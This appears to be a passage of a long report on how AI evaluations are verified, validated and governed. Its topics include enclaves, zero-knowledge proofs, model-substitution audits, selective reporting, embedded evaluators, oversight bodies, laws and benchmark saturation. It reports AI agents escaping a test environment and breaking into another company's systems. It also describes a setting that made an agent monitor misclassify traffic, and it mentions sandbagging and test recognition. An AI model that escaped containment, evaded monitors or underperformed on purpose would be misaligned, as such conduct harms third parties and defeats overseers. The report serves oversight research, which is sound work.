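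In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first test of one organisation's model on another's benchmark with both kept secret. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave on private items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They also tested it on secret prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran. Either could black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts called only agreed functions that cannot send data out. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

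According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break these guarantees. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and employed many of the researchers. The evaluators therefore depended on the chip makers being independent of Google and on the software having no security flaws.

Enclaves can have flaws, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them. They suggest repeating a test on hardware from different makers so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the test items or the model's weights.

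### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a secret model gave certain answers without revealing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on each test item, and computes a proof that weights with that hash produce the given output from that item. A further proof can combine these proofs and reveal only the total score. If a customer later doubts a reply, they can challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

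Anyone can check such a proof quickly, but producing one takes a great deal of computing power. The language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 parameters, yet proving a single token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take 16 days.

Later systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares its own proving times with those of zkLLM, a system from 2024. For the models below, its figures imply roughly these times per token:

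| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 0.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.015 to 0.024 seconds | No |

Part of the gap comes from Sable's faster GPU. At these rates, 500 questions of 200 tokens each would take zkLLM about 11 hours and Sable about half an hour. Sable would need at least three months for an agent that reads and writes a million tokens on each of 500 tasks, and the time per token rises with the length of the text.

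Some methods save time by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only parts of it for checking, but those parts expose some of the weights. By comparison, a full zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds in the paper's measurements.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that most earlier systems have a more basic fault. They prove the results of a simplified copy that uses whole-number arithmetic, while the model that customers use rounds differently and can diverge from the copy on long texts. Song's system records the real computation and proves a random sample of its blocks. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the system checks k blocks, the chance of catching at least one bad block is

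1 − (1 − σ)^k

With 10 blocks, the chance of catching an error is 99.9 per cent if half the work is wrong but only 40 per cent if 5 per cent is. By default, Song aims to catch only computations that are at least half wrong, because swapping in a cheaper model makes nearly all of the work wrong. A proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not yet proved that this version hides the weights. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher.

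Even with faster proofs, the developer would still see the test items, because whoever computes the proof has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that South and colleagues assume the developer can see the whole audit. An enclave can keep both the model and the test secret, so it is the better choice for a private test, even though it requires trusting a chip maker.

### Is the API serving the stated model?

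If the developer offers neither an enclave nor a proof, an outsider can still check the model's replies for signs that it has been swapped. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit companies that resell access to other developers' models. Their method relies on models giving some answers more often than others when asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random. They ask five such questions 1,000 times each through the developer's own API and 50 times each through the reseller's, then compare the answers with a chi-squared test.

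Suppose the real model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies and the reseller's picks it in 20 of 50. If we sort the replies into "7" and "anything else", chi-squared is 7.9 and the p-value is 0.005. Miao and colleagues combine the p-values from their J questions like this:

T = (1/J) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If the other four p-values are all 0.5, they contribute nothing to T, and the combined p-value is 0.025. One question with a very low p-value can therefore make the combined p-value low, which helps if a dishonest reseller recognises some of the questions and sends them to the real model.

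The researchers tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 models. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct in more than 99.5 per cent of cases, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

Subtler substitutions are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell models from copies with weights stored at lower precision, a common way to save money, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Another test, which compares the distributions of whole replies, did no better than chance when only 20 per cent of the replies came from the substitute model. Auditors can learn more from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, but they need a copy of the weights to know what those probabilities should be. A provider can also recognise famous benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

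*CertClaim* (2026) warns that several of these tests can also raise false alarms, mistaking an honest provider's change of settings for a substitution. Miao and colleagues found that even minor configuration changes made their test reject some models. A rejection is therefore a reason to ask the provider what changed, not proof of fraud.

All these tests need a trusted reference. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares the tools that models choose, suggests using the developer's API as the reference when auditing resellers of a closed model. That can't work when the developer is under suspicion. But an evaluator could record the answers a model gives most often during a safety test and compare them with the public version's after release. A match would be some evidence that the developer hadn't replaced the model entirely, though a developer who knew the questions could make another model imitate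 the answers.

### When a developer reports only its best run

A score can come from the stated model and still mislead if the developer tested many variants and reported the highest score. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and the errors in their ratings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top rating will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 variants, it will be about 20 points too high.

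If the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten ratings will be about 22 points above the average, and half of that gap will be due to luck.

Selective reporting is just as serious for a safety test that a model must pass. A model with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

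The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and others, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that Meta tested 27 private variants there while preparing to release Llama 4, then published the top scorer. Meta's announcement in April 2025 quoted an Arena rating for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which differed from the model it released. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer and promised to update their policies. When they added the released model, it ranked far lower.

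The operators also disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. That use is reasonable as long as the published rating comes only from votes cast after the developer chose a version, so that any luck that helped the version win doesn't count. The 20-point figure isn't an estimate of Meta's advantage, because Meta's variants differed in quality and the errors in their ratings may have been larger or smaller.

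Registering runs in advance makes selective reporting visible. Before each run, the developer or evaluator would enter these in a public register:

- hashes of the model, items and scoring code
- the number of attempts and the settings
- the rule for choosing which result to publish.

Every entry must later get a score or an explanation of why there isn't one. A reader who finds 27 entries and only one score has reason to be suspicious. An enclave could enforce this rule by writing to the public log before it loads the test items, so that an abandoned run would leave an entry without a score.

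A register can't show runs that nobody entered. If the benchmark is public, a developer can test ten variants privately, then run the best one again and register only that run. Rerunning it removes the advantage of a lucky attempt, but the variant may still score well because it happens to suit those particular items. Keeping the items secret solves this problem if every run has to go through the evaluator, who can then count the runs and hold back some items for the final run.

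### Why a verified score can still be a bad measurement

With all these methods in place, an outsider could know, for example, that a certain model got 412 of 500 items right, that the agreed code marked the answers and that nobody hid another run. But South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The answer key might still be wrong, or the items might reward recall instead of reasoning.

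Secrecy makes these faults harder to find. Aggarwal and Hu could search SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests because anyone can download it. If its tasks had been private, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own audit. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for opening evaluators' work to scrutiny compelling. They propose matching the level of secrecy to the need for it, with more openness in less sensitive fields.

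Publishing a random sample of items is a useful compromise. In the maths example, the lottery has already chosen 50 items, and experts could solve them without seeing the key. If they found 3 flawed, they would estimate that 6 per cent of the whole test is flawed, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 16 per cent. They could also check whether the items cover the subject. The draw has to be random because an evaluator that chose the sample would be tempted to show its best items. The evaluator must also commit to the items before the draw, so that it can't repair the ones the public will see.

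Each published sample uses up a tenth of this test, because developers can then train on those 50 items. If the test covers a subject such as making viruses, publishing even one item might be dangerous. In that case the evaluator could show the sample only to outside experts who agree to keep it secret, and publish their verdict on each item next to its hash.

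## Who can validate evaluations, with what access, and who checks them?

Experts can check a secret sample of test items without access to the model. They need only the items, the answer key and enough time. Most other checks need something the developer controls, such as the model, the records of its runs or the people who ran the test.

### What each kind of check needs

In this table, "yes" means that the check can't go ahead without something, and "helps" means that having it makes the check stronger.

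| Check | Items and key | Scoring code | Traces | Model | Training data | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item audit | Yes | Helps | Helps | No | No | No |
| Replication | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes, the same version | No | Helps |
| Trace audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps | No | Helps |
| Planted-property trial | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes, the weights | Helps | Helps |
| Criterion study | No | No | No | Yes, as customers use it | No | No |
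| Proof of execution | Hashes | Hash | Hashes | Hash | No | Yes |

An outsider can audit a public benchmark, or study how a released model performs at work, without asking the developer. A planted-property trial on a company's newest model requires the most from the developer, which must either hand over the weights so that someone else can train a copy of the model or do the training itself. With proof of execution, the evaluator may see only hashes and a signature, but the developer's engineers have to set up the system that produces them.

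The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that replicating an evaluation may require a nearly identical model and full details of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Developers often find these difficult to provide.

For criterion studies, even a fully open developer may not have the evidence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish upstream information, about how a model was built, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Developers hold the upstream information, but the downstream information stays with the organisations that deploy and use the model, and often nobody collects it. Organisations that use a system can also lack information about the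 system itself. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside firm for data about its algorithm, and it failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely records.

Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to write a plan before testing starts that names the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. A separate oversight body would then decide whether the request for access is proportionate. If the evaluator never receives the evidence, it could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer might pass by withholding unfavorable evidence.

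### Checking the developer's test or bringing another

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine the developer's own work, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply different methods. The first three rows of this table list confirmatory assessments, and the last two list robustness assessments.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Access | What it can miss |
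|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns important tests | A near-identical model, prompts and scoring rules | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the design measures what it claims to | Test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods | Mistakes in running the test |
| Holistic review | Asks whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion | Documents on risks, tests and decisions | Differences between the documents and what people do |
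| Open-ended assessment | Applies the assessor's own tests | A representative model, perhaps with less safety training | Whatever the assessor's own methods are bad at finding |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | A model with its safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

The methodology review is the closest of these to a validation study. A reviewer might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, or whether a hacking exercise rewards skill at real attacks or skill at puzzles. The reviewer can do this from documents, so a developer that refuses to share its model has no good reason to refuse a methodology review.

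An open-ended assessment provides a different kind of evidence because a second team can use unrelated tests. If both teams reach the same conclusion, an error in one test is less likely to explain it. If they disagree, at least one test may be faulty, or the tests may measure different things, and someone has to examine both to find out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and examine a broader range of the company's risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that nobody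 can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

A high level doesn't make a test valid. Brundage and colleagues cover validity in a separate principle, which asks auditors to safeguard construct validity and ecological validity (how closely a test resembles real conditions). They also want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only check the company's.

Both schemes come from interested parties. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers and recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would benefit from deeper access.

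### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that some evaluators should work inside the developer's offices, with access to systems, documents and staff similar to that of an employee doing the same kind of work.

Their best evidence is a trial in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one software setting made Anthropic misclassify its agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only API access would have had almost no chance of finding it.

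Embedding evaluators can also save time after an accident, because they already know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements. And the developer doesn't have to send login details for its most sensitive systems over the internet, where attackers might steal them.

The next attempt showed that access alone achieves little. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was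 "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Investigators who rely on AI to analyse traces have to validate it on traces that people have already labelled, and six days leave little time for that.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

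| Evaluator | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
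| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal states, to monitor training and correct faults | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Critics soon complained that this wasn't what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

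The limits matter more for some questions than for others. Transluce's project is the closest of the four to a validation study, because it examines the tests themselves. Transluce mainly needs the tests, their results and models to run them on, and OpenAI has agreed to supply a selection of all three. Time may be the greater constraint, since the first assessment lasts six weeks. But an evaluator checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures would need to talk freely to staff and read their messages. None of the four projects examines this, as thezvi points out.

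Charnock and colleagues recommend much broader terms. Evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and receive whatever they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. Companies worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that banks and nuclear inspectors use: supervised rooms, company-owned devices, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

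### Who pays, chooses, publishes and owns the test

An evaluator can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer. To judge independence, a reader has to know who pays for the work, who picks the evaluator, who decides what the public sees and who owns the test.

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that whoever assesses a company from the inside should do no other major business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

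Kalkar and colleagues compare AI companies paying their evaluators directly to the market for credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The researchers propose that the law should make AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since paying per fault would create a different bias.

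OpenAI chose its four evaluators, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases it must also approve each member of their teams. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

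Some bias would remain even if the company didn't choose its evaluator. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share friends, former employers and views about AI risk with the people they assess. An evaluator with no financial stake may still look hardest for the faults that this group worries about. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are much harder to detect than financial ones.

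**Publication.** Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information and would let evaluators disclose major cuts.

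Under Apollo's terms, for example, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

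METR has handled similar limits by describing them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies supplied their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they can see which conclusions require trusting METR.

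Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they could then complete only the favourable assessments and withdraw from the others. A public register, like the one for test runs, would at least show which assessments ended early.

**Ownership of the test.** OpenAI selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is used to score some of OpenAI's own models, and later audited those tasks itself. An outsider should repeat the audit, even if nobody suspects dishonesty. In commercial work, the client often helps to set the standard as well. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works with clients "a hundred percent of the time" to define what "good" means. The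 client's advice is valuable because it usually knows its own product best, but it also benefits from a standard that the product can meet. An evaluator can reduce this problem by settling the standard before testing starts and publishing who proposed it.

### A competent evaluator can use an invalid test

An evaluator who passes all four of these checks may still draw a false conclusion from a bad test. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evidence that someone can apply a method properly from evidence that the method supports the claim, which are easy to confuse when reading a certificate. They refer to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories.

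Proficiency testing checks the person or laboratory. A provider sends every participant the same sample, whose correct result it already knows, and compares their answers. For an AI evaluation, the sample could be an open model and a fixed set of questions. Suppose competent evaluators get an average score of 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points. An evaluator who reports 70 is

z = (70 − 62) / 2 = 4

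standard deviations away, and has probably used the wrong prompt, settings or scorer. If everyone else reports between 60 and 64, they have shown that they can run the test. They haven't shown that it measures reasoning, because all of them would get about 62 even if it measured recall.

Method validation checks the test. Kalkar and colleagues point to examples in drug and nuclear regulation. American drug regulators ask in their guidance for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its intended purpose. In nuclear regulation, engineers compare a computer model's predictions with experimental results. In forensic science, researchers carry out "scientific foundation reviews" to examine how much evidence supports a method and where it stops working.

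Planted-property models can be used to check both an evaluation method and the evaluators who apply it. Suppose researchers validate a sandbagging test on 20 planted models and catch 18. If a new evaluator applies the same method to the same models, without knowing the answers, and catches only 11, the evaluator is probably doing something wrong. If five experienced evaluators each catch about 11, the method is probably worse than the first study suggested.

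Someone who knows a sample is a test may take more care than usual, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing samples with known answers into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic schemes do. This would be difficult with an embedded team that has spent months on one company's models, but fairly easy with people who grade answers or label traces. A supervisor could add 20 traces with known verdicts to every 500 and record how many the grader gets right.

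Few AI evaluators can offer either kind of evidence. In Fathom's interviews, Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI says that clients can't tell who is able to do the work. Researchers also doubt the methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the test's specific settings.

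### Who would check the evaluators?

Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that would assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. An IVO can't credibly certify its own staff and methods, so they divide the work:

| Body | Its job | What others do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Validation institution, such as a university laboratory or measurement institute | Studies the methods and publishes materials that others can use to repeat the studies | IVOs use the methods on products |
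| Standards body | Sets minimum requirements for design, methods and reports | IVOs apply the requirements |
| Certification body | Tests individual evaluators' skill | The oversight body approves organisations |
| IVO | Evaluates a particular system and justifies its choice of method | Regulators, courts and buyers decide what to do about the result |
| Oversight body | Approves IVOs for particular kinds of work and inspects samples of it | It does no evaluations itself |

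Approval would cover only a defined field, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors would need separate approval to assess a model's hacking skills. The oversight body would inspect a random sample of evaluations, as well as high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An IVO that failed repeatedly could lose its approval.

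Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees companies' financial auditors. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards.

Under these proposals, the oversight body has to decide whether an IVO has justified its method, but for many questions no validated method exists for comparison. Kalkar and colleagues accept this, and would begin by checking expertise and record-keeping, then require validated methods as these become available. In the meantime, IVOs would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. This seems sensible, but the early approvals would mostly cover expertise and record-keeping, and a customer who sees a state's approval on a report may well take it as approval of the test.

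Several of the bodies in the table don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluation. The proposal's supporters also have an interest in it. Chowdhury, one of the paper's main contributors, runs a company that sells evaluation services, and Fathom campaigns for IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues propose restrictions that would bind such companies, though, including a ban on selling advice or repairs to the firms they evaluate.

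### What the rules require

Governments have started to give outside evaluators a legal role. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the American laws and the passages that Charnock and colleagues quote from the EU and Illinois texts.

| Rule | Who has to do something | Timing | What it asks of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Published in 2025 | To be "adequately qualified", independent and external |
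| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state's IVO designation | Designation by 2028 | Expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration by 2029 | To register with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, which must hire an auditor every year | Audits from 2028 | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies |
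| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer for a pilot with up to five IVOs | Passed in May 2026 | To assess systems against risk standards set by the state |

SB 813 doesn't oblige any developer to get an evaluation. It calls for "documented" methods, but a method can be thoroughly documented without anyone having shown that it works. None of the state requirements in the table includes a validation study. The EU clause quoted there covers who does the evaluating and doesn't address whether the test supports the claim.

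Illinois law places the strongest duty on developers to bring in an outsider, but the yearly audit it requires is "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that explains how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could confirm that the developer published its framework without checking whether the tests in it can detect such a risk.

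Some proposals go a little further. An Ohio bill, HB 628, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) whose methods are rigorous enough for the risks they assess, and let the state withdraw a licence when the methods become obsolete. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months and ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop evaluation standards. Neither had become law by October 2026.

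Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

The missing requirement could matter in Connecticut, where a company that passes an IVO's assessment can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case. Someone suing the company over harm from its system would then need an expert to explain why the test didn't measure the danger, and that expert would need access to the test.

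## How long does a validation last, and how are tests updated?

A company may be sued years after the assessment it relies on, and by then the test may no longer measure what it once did. A validation can expire in four ways, even if nobody changes the test.

Models' scores can get close to the maximum. If every leading model gets at least 95 per cent on GSM8K, the few remaining failures may come mostly from faulty questions.

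Items can leak into training data, so that a high score increasingly reflects memory.

Developers can optimise for a test without seeing its items. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer that trained heavily on those topics could raise its model's measured horizon, perhaps unintentionally, without making the model better at other work.

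New systems can also score well in ways that older ones couldn't, as agents did when they copied fixes from software projects' histories. SWE-bench Verified had more than one of these problems when OpenAI withdrew its support, less than two years after releasing it.

### How quickly do benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, carried out the analysis of 60 benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compared the gap with the error they expected in it:

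R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. The usual formula divides by the number of items, n, but this would give tiny errors for the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items, so they divide by √n instead. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the top two scores are 90 and 85 per cent. Dividing by √n gives a standard error of 9.9 points for the gap and an index of 0.77, which is high, while dividing by n gives an error of 2.1 points and an index of 0.003, which is very low.

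They report that switching to n left only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks in the same category but hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak evidence that about half of them are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the error, which shrinks as items are added. The study also found no sign that keeping items private delays saturation, but it included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit.

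Individual tests can become saturated quickly. METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared that tier saturated.

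### When to check a test again

With lifetimes this uneven, a fixed schedule such as one review a year will be too slow for some tests. An evaluator should also check a test whenever something that the original validation relied on has changed:

| What changed | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It may have seen the items in training, or may recognise the test | Its scores on fresh items, and its behaviour when told that it is or isn't being tested |
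| Its tools | Web search can turn a reasoning test into a search test | A sample of traces, for shortcuts |
| The harness | New prompts or time limits can raise or lower scores | A few older models, run with both harnesses |
| The scorer | It may be stricter, looser or biased towards certain models | Stored answers, marked by both scorers and by experts |
| The items | New or corrected items may need a different ability | Blind solutions by experts, and the same models' scores on both versions |
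| The intended use | Evidence that a test ranks models doesn't show that any of them is safe | The validity argument, from the beginning |

A change in how a test is used is easy to overlook because the test stays the same. A company might write a virology test to compare its models and later use it to decide whether to release one, without anyone checking what score is low enough for a safe release.

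### Six ways to update a test

The maker of an expired test can repair it, extend it or start again. Each choice preserves some of the evidence for its validity:

| Update | Evidence that carries over | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| Correct faulty items | Results on the unchanged items | Expert checks of the corrected items, and models' scores on them |
| Add harder items | Evidence about the old items | Whether the new items measure the same ability |
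| Draw fresh items on a schedule | Checks of how the maker finds and scores items | The difficulty and error rate of each batch |
| Generate items by rule | Checks of the rule and its answers | Whether models have learned the rule instead of the ability |
| Rotate held-out sets | Most of it, if the maker divided the items at random | Whether any set has leaked |
| Replace the test | The definition of the ability, and any outcome measured outside the test | Nearly everything else |

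Harder items are risky because they can be hard for the wrong reason. Adding a page of irrelevant text to a school maths problem makes it harder, but the problem then mostly tests reading. The test's maker should check that models that do well on the old items also tend to do well on the new ones, using only models whose scores are not close to zero or full marks on either set.

LiveCodeBench and LiveBench add new items over time. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates, so testers can score each model using only problems published after its training ended. LiveBench regularly replaces questions and bases many of them on recent material. Adding new items reduces leaks, but a score of 70 per cent on the January questions isn't comparable with 65 per cent on the June ones. Contest organisers may also start writing problems that AI can't easily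 solve, which would make later batches harder for models even if human contestants notice no difference.

A rule can produce unlimited items. A rule for the baker problem might read "a baker sells N loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon", with the answer 1.5N. Someone has to check that N is always even, because if N were 13, the baker would sell six and a half loaves in the afternoon. A million items from this rule would still test only one kind of two-step problem, and a model that had learned to multiply by 1.5 would get them all right. Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 benchmarks built from templates with 46 others and found no significant difference in saturation.

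To rotate held-out sets, a test maker could write 1,000 items at the start, divide them at random into five sets of 200, and use one set a year. The sets would be about equally hard, and if the first leaked, the others would still be secret. But all 1,000 items date from the first year, so the last set may be too easy by the time anyone uses it.

### How to put two versions on one scale

Suppose models average 70 per cent on an old test and newer models average 60 per cent on its replacement. The newer models may be worse, or the new items may be harder. Linking separates these possibilities by putting scores from both versions on one scale.

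The simplest method uses the Rasch model, the formula behind Truong and colleagues' search for faulty items, with θ for a model's ability and b for an item's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 0.3 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. Two versions of a test analysed separately can therefore have different zero points.

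The evaluator can use items that appear in both versions to measure how far apart the zero points are. Suppose ten items are shared, and their average difficulty is 0.5 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one. The items haven't changed, so values on the new scale must be 0.3 higher, and the evaluator subtracts 0.3 from each of them. A model with an ability of 1.9 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 1.6 on the old one. Its chance of solving a shared item of average difficulty is 75 per cent on either scale.

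Shared items are most useful when models sometimes get them right and sometimes wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a chapter on test design, gives the information one answer provides about a model's ability as P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50 per cent and 0.03 when it is 97 per cent. An item that was hard for last year's models but is trivial for this year's is therefore a poor link between them.

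### What happens when the shared items leak

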